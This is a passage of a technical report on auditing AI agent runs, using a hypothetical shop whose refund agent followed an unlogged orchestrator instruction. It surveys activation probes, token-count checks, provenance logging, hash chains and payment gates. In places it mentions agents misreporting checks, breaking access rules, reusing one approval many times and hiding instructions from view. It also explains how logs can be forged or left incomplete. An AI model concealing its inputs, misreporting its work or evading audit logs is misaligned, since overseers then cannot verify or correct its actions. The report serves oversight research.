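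A fingerprint from Monday could show that the shop's file did not contain the input the model had received, if the auditor could rule out a different model or numerical precision. It would not reveal the missing words. A match would not prove that the file was genuine, either. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model and save a valid fingerprint.

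Karvonen and colleagues' own method instead checks the choice of each token. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the verifier can reuse. When the verifier used the same input, model and seed as the provider, more than 98% of their tokens matched. The team used this method to detect changes to the model and its sampling settings. A missing instruction should also cause mismatches, at least where it changed what the model was likely to say.

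Most outside auditors cannot run either check. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that such methods need the model's weights, the readable input and the sampling seed, and that customers of closed models never have all three. The shop could use these methods if it ran an open-weight model and had saved the fingerprints or seeds. With a closed model, it would need the provider to do the comparison, and the provider might be the one under suspicion.

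### Reading the model's internal state

Activations may contain an instruction that the agent never mentioned. Shi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful directives from harmless ones using a model's activations. The models were free to mention their instructions in the training runs, but the prompt forbade this in the test runs. In three models, the classifier was correct on all 39, 87 and 65 test cases. They note that this is partly expected, since a model that obeys a directive has to represent it somewhere. The classifier also only had to choose between two known categories, which is much easier than recovering the wording of an unknown instruction.

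*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model (the "oracle") trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Its training tasks include questions about system prompts. An investigator records activations from the model under inspection and writes a question with placeholder tokens. Software adds the recorded values to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders, and the oracle answers in words. In the version that *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes, the oracle and the model under inspection are copies of the same chat model, each with its own small set of added parameters. The investigator takes activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt.

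An oracle might also answer from clues in the text instead of from the hidden information. To rule this out, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) includes a test in which models with different secret words all give the same reply, so only the activations can reveal the word. The paper also reports that fine-tuning an oracle can create blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle finds no hidden instruction, an auditor should therefore ask whether the oracle could have recognised that kind of instruction.

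A more basic obstacle for past runs is that someone must have saved the refund agent's activations on Monday. If an auditor recomputes them from the prompt on file, the input will lack the orchestrator's line, and no oracle can find the line in the resulting activations. Ong and colleagues estimate that storing a 70-billion-parameter model's final-layer activations for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes, or about 67 megabytes per request. The orchestrator's line would fit in less than 200 bytes. A company that planned ahead to save the activations could have saved the prompt in far less space.

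These methods make more sense while a suspect system is still running, especially if the operator refuses to disclose its prompt and the provider agrees to examine the model. They might also detect a change that a provider made directly to the model's calculations, which would not appear in any saved prompt.

### Clues in the surviving logs

Billing data may show that text is missing. Providers usually report how many input tokens they processed, and an auditor can compare this count with the length of the saved input. Wang and colleagues sent short messages to 75 services that offered open-weight models and calculated how many tokens each message should have used. On 44% of the services, the reported count differed from what the model's official template would produce. Nine services consistently reported 1 to 25 tokens too many, which suggests they were adding hidden text.

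If the shop's harness had saved the token count for each call, the auditor could subtract the length of the prompt on file, the tool definitions and the saved messages. A constant surplus of, say, 18 tokens that first appeared on Monday morning would indicate when the line was added and how long it was. Finding no surplus would be weaker evidence that nothing was added, because the reported count can leave out added text, as it did when OpenAI added a sentence to prompts for GPT-4o mini.

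*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) introduces a method for determining which agent wrote each part of a document when the logs are missing. Each agent's software uses a secret key to slightly alter the probabilities of the words the agent chooses, which leaves a pattern in its text. An auditor with the keys can later scan the combined document for these patterns to identify each agent's text and where it begins and ends.

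Nian and colleagues report that it assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent in systems of four to six agents. With all agent identifiers removed, attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. That is clearly better than the 0% to 4.2% for other methods, but if the measure is ordinary accuracy, picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time.

This method can identify who wrote a text, but it can't recover missing instructions. If the orchestrator's wording had ended up in a weekly report, the hidden pattern might show that the orchestrator wrote it. In Monday's replies to customers, the pattern would show only that the refund agent wrote them, which the auditor already knows. The shop would also have had to install the system beforehand. *AgentMark* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's choice of actions, so that an investigator can check where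 a run came from even if some steps are missing from its log. It also has to be set up before the run.

### What an inferred instruction can prove

An audit report should treat an inferred instruction as a lead and keep it separate from anything the auditor found in a record. The shop's policy 3 lets the agent skip proof of purchase only when its prompt allows it. A reconstructed line that fits all forty refunds makes compliance more likely, but it does not prove that the missing prompt contained that line, so the verdict should remain undecidable. Nian and colleagues similarly say that their recovery method cannot check policies or repair altered records.

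The case against this rule is that investigators often rely on circumstantial evidence, and a real fault could continue while they wait for a document that no longer exists. The certainty an auditor needs should depend on the consequences of the finding. An 80% chance that something is adding text to the agent's prompt is a good reason to suspend small refunds for an afternoon, but not to accuse a vendor or dismiss an employee. Wang and colleagues likewise caution that a positive result from their test does not prove misconduct by a provider.

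Auditors can say more firmly that the prompt on file is incomplete than what is missing from it, because they can reject that prompt without knowing the actual one. A failed fingerprint check, a consistent surplus of tokens, or forty replies that are all very unlikely under the prompt on file could each support this finding. Auditors should report which other causes they ruled out, which candidate instructions they tried, and how often the same method raises false alarms on runs with nothing hidden.

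The auditor should also consider who benefits from the inference. If the shop lost its own prompt logs and then argues that some unknown instruction must have authorised the refunds, the auditor should be more sceptical than if someone with nothing to gain had argued the same. Otherwise an operator could be better off losing a prompt than keeping it.

An auditor should also be able to test a good inference. If the orchestrator told the agent to skip receipts for claims below $200 for one week, the agent should have started skipping them at a particular time and still required receipts for larger claims. The orchestrator may also have sent the same text to other agents whose logs survive. If the auditor finds the instruction in one of those logs, they can cite that log as evidence instead of the inference.

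## How can every instruction be recorded at the point where it takes effect?

The forty refunds would have been easy to explain if the shop had kept the refund agent's complete input for each call to the model. The harness has that text in memory, including the orchestrator's line, just before it sends each request. Saving it takes little code, but common logging tools leave it out by default.

### What standard logging keeps by default

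OpenTelemetry, the telemetry standard that Zhu and Pu imitated in their tests, sets a requirement level for each field in a trace. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the name of the operation, recommends the temperature and the numbers of input and output tokens, and makes the system instructions and the messages sent to the model opt-in. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers single calls to a model, also makes the system instructions opt-in. An ordinary trace of Monday's refunds could therefore show that a call used 11,258 input tokens at temperature 0 without containing any of the input text.

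An older text, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events*, lets logging software capture inputs and outputs only if the application has turned this on. Its reasons include the volume of data and the risk that users' personal information will end up in a logging service.

Keeping the text has become more practical. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that early versions of the conventions created a separate event for every message, which made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.37 replaced these events with separate fields for system instructions, input messages and output messages.

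OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository and no longer maintains the old page, according to its notice *Moved*. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, reports that the new version is still in development, content capture is still opt-in, and support varies by programming language.

An operator who turns the text fields on can still lose an instruction. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of fields as they stood at the move, lets logging software filter or shorten both the instructions and the messages. The instructions field covers only text sent separately from the chat history, and instructions inside the history go in the messages field. The orchestrator's line could have been in either, so the shop would need both. Tool definitions have their own field, but OpenTelemetry advises against filling in their optional properties by default because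 the list can be large. An operator who wants to keep vendors' tool descriptions should check that the logging software saves them.

### Saving the input at the model call

The best place to save the input is the last point where the operator's own software handles the request. Software placed there, between the harness and the provider, is called middleware, and Chen and colleagues used it to build TraceElephant. The middleware copies the request exactly as the harness assembled it, including the instructions, messages, tool definitions and settings, then forwards it to the provider. It also saves the response and the model version the provider reports, then passes the response to the harness.

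The middleware has to run after everything else that edits the prompt. A logger inside the code that fills in the shop's template would miss a rule that another component added for that call only, and it would save old tool results that the harness was about to trim. If the middleware also saves the input before the harness can run any tool, a crash cannot leave a payment in the log without the input that led to it.

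The middleware also needs to save retries and the calls in which a model summarises old messages or an orchestrator writes a task. The operator can enforce this by giving only the middleware the provider's access key, so that no other component can call the model directly. An agent with a command line and another key could still reach a different model. Shah and Kathrotia list such unlogged side channels as an unsolved problem.

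An exact copy of the request also records some controls that are not text, such as the temperature and the model name. A tool that the harness withheld is harder to spot in the copy. If the refund agent had no receipt-lookup tool on Monday, the saved list of tools would be shorter than usual, and an auditor would have to notice the difference. The harness should therefore also log any rule that removed a tool or chose a different model.

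### Labelling each piece of the input

A saved prompt would show the line about receipts, but it might not show who wrote it. By the time the request reaches the middleware, the harness has joined text from several authors into one block. The harness therefore has to label each piece with its author, channel and version when it arrives, and keep those labels as it assembles the input.

The labels also allow a useful check. If an input consists of pieces $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the harness can join the labelled pieces again and compare the result with the request it is about to send:

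$$x_k \stackrel{?}{=} s_1 \oplus s_2 \oplus \dots \oplus s_n$$

If the two differ, some text entered the input without a label or changed after the harness labelled it. At the shop, this check would have caught the orchestrator's line even without a separate channel for the orchestrator.

The author's name has to come from the software that received the text, not from the text itself, because an attacker can write "From the refunds manager" at the top of a web page. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which a single planted line made a simple provenance check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that requested it fixed this.

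Here is what a full record might contain for the $60 kettle refund, with invented names and numbers and abbreviated hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. In practice no two texts have the same hash, so it can identify the text.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Call | Run 417, call 2, Monday 09:42:16 |
| Component | Refund agent, acting for the shop, harness version 5.2 |
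| Model and settings | Model name and version; temperature 0; free choice of tools; no tools withheld |
| Piece 1 | Standing instructions, template version 12. Author: refunds manager. Channel: prompt store. Hash a91c |
| Piece 2 | "Skip proof of purchase for orders under $200 this week." Author: orchestrator, in its run 52, call 8, Monday 08:55. Channel: the template's gap for exceptions. Approval: none. Hash 5e07 |
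| Piece 3 | Definitions of the order-lookup, receipt-lookup and payment tools. Authors: the shop for the lookups, the vendor for the payment tool. Channel: shop's code and vendor's server, copied 08:30. Hash c442 |
| Piece 4 | Message about a cracked kettle. Author: customer. Channel: chat window. Hash 07bd |
| Piece 5 | The agent's request to look up order 8821, and the result. Authors: refund agent and order system. Channel: tool result for call 1. Hash 9d16 |
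| Whole input | Hash f3b8; 11,240 tokens by the harness's count, 11,258 by the provider's |
| Output | Request to pay $60 on order 8821; no reasoning returned |
| Action | Payment tool ran at 09:42:18 and returned payment number 3057 |
| Authority | Permission to refund up to $200 per order; first use for this order |
| Previous record | Hash 61ea |
| Known gaps | Text added by the provider, hidden reasoning, state of the provider's cache |

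The approval entry is evidence of whether the refunds manager agreed to the exception, which the auditor could not determine from the prompt and its authors' names. An entry of "none" shows a violation only if the manager cannot approve exceptions outside the system, such as by phone. The auditor can also follow the link to the record of the orchestrator's call to see what the orchestrator had read when it wrote the line.

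The hash of the previous record helps an auditor detect later changes to the log.

### Storing each piece once

Saving the whole input for every call looks wasteful because each input repeats nearly all of the one before. Take a run of 50 calls with a system prompt of 10,000 tokens, in which each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history. Full copies of all 50 inputs would contain

$$50 \times 10{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 3{,}050{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

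The harness can instead store each piece once and let every call's record refer to it by its hash. The store then holds

$$10{,}000 + 50 \times 2{,}000 = 110{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

which is about one twenty-eighth as much. At roughly four bytes per token, the run needs 440 kilobytes of text instead of 12 megabytes. The references add a little. The record for call $k$ lists $k+1$ pieces, so the 50 records together list 1,325 hashes, and at 32 bytes each these take up about 42 kilobytes.

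The saving grows with the length of the run. A run of 100 calls would need 11.1 million tokens as full copies, but only 210,000 if the harness stored each piece once. Runs can also share pieces, so the shop would store its standing instructions once for all forty refunds.

The amount of storage needed depends heavily on how the harness divides the text. If it treats the whole system prompt as one piece and the prompt includes the current time, the hash changes on every call and the harness stores all 10,000 tokens again. The 50-call run then needs 600,000 tokens. Splitting the prompt where its template inserts values avoids this and also gives the orchestrator's line its own entry.

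A hash cannot reproduce the text it identifies, so deleting a shared piece of text leaves every record that refers to it incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia, whose design also uses pointers to a separate store, say that if part of a conversation goes into an agent's long-term memory, the operator must keep the original messages for as long as the memory exists. Otherwise an auditor could find a note in memory that small claims need no receipt, but not the messages it came from.

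### Whether an available instruction was the cause

The labels and links form a provenance graph, which an auditor can follow backward from a payment. Wang and colleagues' survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, builds such a graph from two kinds of nodes, texts and events. It adapts most of the relations between nodes from PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's general standard for provenance. In the kettle case, the orchestrator's call *generated* the line about receipts, the refund agent's call *used* the line and *generated* a payment request, and the request *triggered* the payment tool.

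The harness can log that a call used a text, but this shows only that the text was in the input. Wang and colleagues point out that a step may consume ten texts and depend on only one, so they treat *depends on* as a separate relation. By the last call of the 50-call run, the input contains the system prompt and 50 additions, so the graph links the final action to all 51 pieces. These include every recorded text that could have caused the action, but the graph does not show which of them did.

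To find out whether a piece mattered, an investigator can remove it and run the call again. For an action $a$, an input $x$ and a piece $s$, the effect of the piece is

$$\Delta_s = P(a \mid x) - P(a \mid x \text{ without } s)$$

Suppose the refund agent pays without a receipt in 97 of 100 repeats when the input includes the orchestrator's line and in 4 of 100 when it doesn't. The difference of 0.93 is good evidence that the line caused the refund. Repeating a single model call is fairly easy once the input is recorded, because the investigator doesn't have to rebuild the shop's systems or send any money. But the provider must still offer the same model version, and providers retire old ones.

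The test can fail when two instructions call for the same action. If the payment vendor's description also said that small refunds need no proof of purchase, the agent might skip the receipt in 95 of 100 repeats even without the orchestrator's line. The measured effect would be only 0.02, and an investigator might clear the orchestrator, although its line alone would have been enough to make the agent skip the receipt. Removing both texts together would reveal the problem. With 51 pieces there are 1,275 pairs, so the investigator would have to choose the likely ones to test.

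Investigators still need such tests even with more detailed logs. Wang and colleagues advise operators to log each step rather than each token, and to use the saved resources to make runs replayable. They also suggest labeling each link in the graph by how it was established. Links that the harness recorded deserve the most trust, while the reliability of links inferred from replays depends on how well the investigator ran the test. They consider the agent's own account of what it relied on the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a text it did not use or act on one it never mentions.

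### Recording what happens between model calls

A snapshot of each input shows that an instruction disappeared between two calls, but it may not show why. To capture the reason, Shah and Kathrotia proposed state-transfer auditing in November 2026. In this design, the harness writes a record whenever it moves material between an agent's prompt, stored history, long-term memory and the outside world. They define eight such transfers.

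| Transfer | What the harness does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Brings in a tool result or web page | Source, levels of trust and sensitivity, hash, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Builds the model's input | Hashes of rule files, tool definitions and recalled memories |
| Compaction | Replaces old messages with a summary | Which identifiers and user's rules survived; pointer to the full text |
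| Memory write | Saves a note for later runs | Sources, writer, authority, and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | Merges or tidies notes | Sources and authority of each new note; notes it replaced or revoked |
| Action | Runs a tool | Arguments and their sources; the approval and how often the agent has used it |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier state | Which copies it restored; effects that had already taken place |
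| Delegation | Gives a task to another agent | The task, its sources, the permissions passed on, and the result |

The rows for compaction and consolidation cover losses that ordinary logs rarely show. Shah and Kathrotia cite one test in which summarising methods kept on average only 17% of the rules users had set. In another, merging notes removed the limits on how a claim could be used in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. A customer's passing remark could then look like shop policy. Storing each note together with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

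The harness can make most checks by exact comparison. For example, it can look for order numbers that are in the old messages but missing from the summary, or confirm that an agent did not pass on more permissions than it had. Exact comparison cannot show whether a summary has preserved a rule in different words, so a model extracts the user's rules before any untrusted text arrives and later checks the summary against them. This requires an extra model call.

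Counting how often an agent uses each approval also catches an agent that wrongly acts several times on a single approval from a person, which can happen when it retries a task or resumes after a crash. If the refunds manager had approved one exception on Monday and the agent had applied it to forty orders, the count would show forty uses of that approval.

Shah and Kathrotia tested a working version on 240 generated runs. They planted one of six kinds of fault in half of the runs, such as a summary that dropped a rule or an approval that the agent reused after a rollback. They compared their records with OpenTelemetry-style traces and with logs that contained only tool calls.

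| Record | Faulty runs detected | Faulty step identified | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style traces | 23.3% | 10.8% | 35.0% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Transfer records, exact checks only | 91.7% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0% |

Each kind of fault alters something that the new records were designed to capture, so these results are less impressive than they look. Without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite, for example, accuracy at finding the step fell from 98.3% to 83.3%. That is 18 fewer runs, close to the 20 in which a summary had dropped a rule. The experiment confirms that the records work as intended on known faults, but it doesn't show how often such faults occur in real use or how the design would handle an unanticipated one. None of the six faults was an unlogged line in a system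 prompt.

The storage and timing figures are more persuasive. The average record took 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers need about half a megabyte, plus the text itself. Writing the record and running the exact checks took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers, and 82 for the eighth, compaction. That delay is negligible compared with a call to a language model, though these times exclude the checks that need a model.

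Few researchers have worked on this part of the problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and finds more on how agents accumulate and retrieve this information than on how to govern it or recover from errors in it.

### Collecting evidence that the agent cannot change

An agent may report a check it never made, so its own account of a run is poor evidence. HarnessAudit (Liu, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) is a framework designed to avoid relying on such accounts. Before each test, the software derives rules from the task's specification and hides them from the agents. It logs every tool call and every message between agents during the run, and copies the simulated company's data before and after. It loads the rules only after the run has ended, then checks the evidence against them.

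The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and online shopping, and some of the tasks involve refunds. The requests are all legitimate, but agents can make mistakes, such as opening a neighbouring customer's record or passing on details that a colleague should not see.

Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness, using models from around early 2026 that have since been superseded. Overall scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The paper's text gives 0.32 as the best score, but its results list 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.) Agents were usually better at choosing permitted tools than at using them on the right records. In a harness called OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro for completing the work (0.74 against 0.56) but much lower for respecting limits on records (0.17 against 0.71).

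Teams of agents broke more rules than single agents. Compliance fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for tools and from 0.85 to 0.63 for records. In every harness, more than half of the agents on an average task broke at least one rule.

Liu and colleagues also report that agents completing more work tended to break more rules. Their scoring method probably exaggerates this, because it subtracts 0.30 for each serious violation and 0.15 for each minor one, however many actions the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions at the same error rate therefore loses twice as many points, until its score reaches zero.

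HarnessAudit would have given the shop better evidence of what its agents did, but not necessarily of what they were told. Its trace contains tool calls and messages rather than the model's assembled input. For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, it collects the trace from the harnesses' own session logs, so anything a harness doesn't log is missing from the audit too. HarnessAudit could work without the assembled input partly because its task specifications contained the agents' system prompts. On Monday, the trace would have included the orchestrator's line if it had reached the refund agent as a message, but not if the orchestrator had written it directly into the agent's system prompt.

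A fuller test would follow an instruction from its author through prompts, memory and tools to its consequences, and then check whether the operator could undo the damage. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that did this among the 25 entries in their catalogue. Existing benchmarks each covered parts of the chain, but none had strong coverage of the links between texts and actions or of recovery. The catalogue is not exhaustive, since they built it by following citations from 15 starting works, and it omits HarnessAudit. But HarnessAudit is not such a test either, because it does not check whether a record shows which instruction led to which action.

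### What the operator's copy still misses

All the steps so far happen on the operator's side, before the request reaches the provider. If the provider then adds a date or a paragraph of its own, the operator's copy will still show exactly what the shop sent, but it will lack the added text. Only the provider can save the final input that the model read. The 18 extra tokens that the provider counted in the kettle record might be added text or only formatting, and even matching counts would not rule out an addition.

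The operator's copy is even less complete when the provider runs the agents. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, the subagents' calls to the model never pass through the operator's middleware, and their tasks are encrypted. The operator could make those tasks readable by moving the orchestration to its own software, but it would have to build and run that software.

Records can also lack the model's reasoning, because many providers return only a summary of it or none at all. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, so a log of the kettle refund could show that the model used 400 of them before it paid, but not whether it had considered the receipt. The full reasoning would be useful evidence, although it sometimes omits what influenced the model.

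Text that is no longer in the request can also affect the model. Providers' caches are normally harmless, but they can cause problems when an agent abandons a line of work and the harness removes those messages while the server keeps its calculations on them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open-weight models in which the leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache corrected all 25.

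Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly in sessions where the server keeps its state between turns, and less in services that reuse a cache only when the text matches exactly. An operator that runs its own models can record which cache each call used. Commercial services usually hide this information, so the harness can only mark the cache's state as unknown. After a rollback, the harness can reduce the risk by resending the whole prompt without relying on the server's session, or by changing the prompt's opening words so that no cached text matches.

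## How can an auditor tell that nothing was altered or left out?

Suppose the shop keeps full records of its refund agent's runs, and an auditor opens Monday's records a month later. Someone may have edited or deleted entries since then, or the harness may have failed to write some of them. Cryptography can expose edits and deletions well, because an altered entry no longer matches the codes stored around it. It can do very little to reveal an event that nobody recorded, so the auditor needs a second source of information about the same events to find what is missing.

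### A chain of three refunds

In a hash chain, each log entry stores the hash of the entry before it. Real logs compute it with a function such as SHA-256, but a toy function makes the arithmetic easier to follow. For an entry with amount $a$ and stored hash $p$, let

$$H(a, p) = (a + 31p) \bmod 1009$$

which is the remainder after dividing $a + 31p$ by 1009. The refund agent pays $60, $45 and $120, and the harness logs the payments in order. The first entry has no predecessor, so the harness stores 0 in it.

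| Entry | Amount | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | $45 | 60 | 896 |
| 3 | $120 | 896 | 653 |

To check the log, the auditor recomputes each entry's hash and compares it with the one stored in the next entry. If someone changes the second refund to $145, its hash becomes 996. The third entry still contains 896, so the auditor knows that something has changed.

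A careful forger would also replace the 896 in the third entry with 996, so that the three entries agree again. That would change the third entry's own hash from 653 to 726. The auditor can detect this forgery only with a copy of the last hash that the forger couldn't change. The same copy lets the auditor detect an edit to the third entry alone, since no later entry records its hash.

Suppose the agent also refunded $80 between the first two entries, and the harness crashed before logging the refund. The log still contains the same three entries with the same hashes, so every comparison succeeds, including the one with the outside copy. Similarly, a hash chain over Monday's log would verify even without the orchestrator's line about receipts.

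### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. Each has a weakness that matters if the person altering the log works for the operator or has taken over its computers.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None | Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The storage system refuses to delete or reorder entries | The auditor has to trust the storage system, because no hashes link the entries |
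| 2: hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks its link to the next one | Someone who controls the whole log can recompute the later hashes |
| 3: signed | The log's keeper signs entries with a secret key, and outsiders check them with a public one | Whoever holds the secret key can sign a false entry or a second version of the log |

Signatures take little time to create and check. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), a computer with an Apple processor took a median of 0.023 milliseconds to sign a short message and 0.067 milliseconds to check the signature. At that speed, an auditor could check a million signed entries in about 67 seconds.

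Even a signed chain can lose its most recent entries without anyone noticing. In a short test reported in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the check detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's model, time, tool or arguments. It did not detect entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Someone could therefore hide the latest refunds by deleting their entries. An operator can make such deletions detectable by regularly sending the number of entries and the latest hash to someone outside the company.

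### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a system that publishes its latest hash automatically. The recorder intercepts each tool call, writes an entry and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 entries, it builds a Merkle tree by hashing the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. A change to any entry in the batch changes the root, and an auditor can check that an entry belongs to the batch with seven other hashes instead of the other 99 entries.

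The recorder then links the batches. If $M_t$ is the root of batch $t$, it computes

$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

where $\parallel$ joins the two values, and publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain. The entries themselves stay private. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches what is left.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries.

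| Tampering | Detected with the hash chain alone | With batches added | With published hashes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show two auditors different versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, which was one of the ten positions tested. If the positions had been picked at random, the chain would have missed about one change in 10,000. The simulated forger also seems to have left the later hashes unchanged. A forger who recomputed them could defeat an unpublished chain at any position, as in the three-refund example. Publication helps most clearly in the last row, because each version of the log is consistent on its own.

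In the paper's tests, protected logging took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. At the paper's assumed prices, publishing hashes for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

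An intruder can still rewrite a batch until the recorder publishes its hash. At one event per second, a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes. A shop that logged only forty refunds a day would take two and a half days to fill one, so it should publish at fixed times instead.

The guarantees also require at least one of three conditions: the published hashes stay available and unchanged, nobody has compromised the verification keys or outside monitors, or a copy of the log exists on another machine. Even then, an intruder who controls the agent's machine can write false new entries. A published hash cannot restore a lost entry, and an operator can delay publication unless someone is watching for delays.

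Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. Their recorder can reveal a missing batch, but not an event that never reached the recorder. They exclude communication between agents outside the recorded channels, and none of the eight fields in an entry is for the system prompt. An auditor could therefore have used the recorder to prove that nobody altered the entries for Monday's forty payments, even though every entry lacked the orchestrator's line.

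### Writing the entry before the payment

An operator can prevent many omissions by letting an agent act only if the action is recorded. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, which intercepts a model's tool requests before they reach the tool. For each request, Aegis extracts the text of the arguments, checks it for signs of danger and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review, producing signed, hash-chained records as it works.

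Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the gate added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. By comparison, a model call usually takes at least a second. The measured delay covers the extraction, the network round trip, the risk check and the policy check. Nian and colleagues don't list the time for writing the record separately, but signing it should add very little. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks they had prepared and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

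To prevent omissions, a gate should store an entry for the requested refund before letting the payment run, then add the result. If the harness crashes in between, the auditor finds a request without a result and can ask the payment company whether the money moved. The gate also has to refuse all payments when it cannot store entries. Otherwise entries will go missing when the system is failing, which is when an auditor is most likely to need them. *Mandato* (2026) proposes testing a gate for missing records by restarting it and interrupting the services it depends on, and would treat even one missing record as a defect, but it has no results so far.

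A gate cannot record a payment that bypasses it, so the shop should give the payment credentials only to the gate. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gate on protected hardware that can certify which program is running. An outsider could then confirm that nobody had switched the recording off, although a stolen hardware key or a second route to the tool would still defeat the check.

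The gate also records the agent's request, but not necessarily the reason for it. Nian and colleagues found that Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it. On Monday, such a gate would have stored forty well-formed refund requests and nothing from the orchestrator, unless the shop had set it to save the model's input as well.

### Forty payments and thirty-eight entries

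Sequence numbers are the simplest way to find a missing entry. If a log jumps from entry 11 to entry 13, entry 12 was removed or lost after the harness numbered it. But an event that never got a number leaves no gap, so it is better if another party also numbers the events, as a payment company does when it numbers each payment whether or not the shop logs it.

Suppose the payment company's ledger lists 40 refunds for Monday, numbered 3041 to 3080, but the agent's log has 38. The auditor matches the lists by payment number and finds that the log lacks 3052 and 3071. *Mandato* measures completeness as the share of calls that reach the receiving system and have a matching log entry. Here that share is 38 out of 40, or 95%.

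When the ledger shows 40 refunds but the log has only 38, the log's entry numbers can help explain the difference. If they run from 1 to 40 with 12 and 31 missing, the harness recorded all the refunds and two entries disappeared later. If they run from 1 to 38 without a gap, the harness probably never recorded the other two payments. Another program or an employee might have sent them, or the harness might have retried a request and paid the same customer twice. The order numbers in the ledger would show a double payment.

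The auditor should match individual payments instead of comparing totals. If the log had lacked two refunds but listed two others twice, both totals would have been 40.

Two matching lists are good evidence of completeness only if they omit entries for different reasons. Suppose the agent's log misses 5% of refunds and the ledger misses 1%. If the omissions are independent, both will miss 0.05% of refunds, or one in 2,000. If one fault can affect both, the rate could be as high as 1%. A second log that the harness writes from the same data is therefore much weaker evidence than one that the payment company writes from its own data.

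This kind of reconciliation works well for payments because the bank has a record of the money arriving. For an instruction, the nearest equivalent is the sender's log, so the auditor can compare what the orchestrator sent with what the refund agent's harness recorded. But if the same team controls both logs, it could remove the instruction from each.

### Sixty extra tokens

The auditor can also compare the saved input with the provider's token count. Suppose the saved text for one of Monday's calls is 1,400 tokens, but the provider reports 1,460. Similar calls on Friday had 20 extra tokens, which came from the markers that separate messages. The model therefore probably received another 40 tokens on Monday, or roughly 30 English words, that are missing from the record.

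The auditor should first check that the difference is real. The surplus is only about 4% of the text, and counting with the wrong model's tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) could easily produce an error that large.

A normal surplus of 20 would not rule out a missing instruction. In each of these cases, the text on file is 1,400 tokens long.

| What happened before the model read the input | Provider's count | Surplus |
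|---|---|---|
| Nobody added or removed anything | 1,420 | 20 |
| The orchestrator added 40 tokens | 1,460 | 60 |
| The provider added 40 tokens but does not count them | 1,420 | 20 |
| The orchestrator replaced a rule with another of the same length | 1,420 | 20 |
| The orchestrator added 40 tokens, and the harness dropped 40 tokens of old messages | 1,420 | 20 |

The check is more useful for finding text that the shop's software added, because a provider may leave its own additions out of the count, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o mini.

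### Microsoft's incomplete audit log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that the file had been opened. He found the flaw by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, and reported it to Microsoft immediately. He describes this in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

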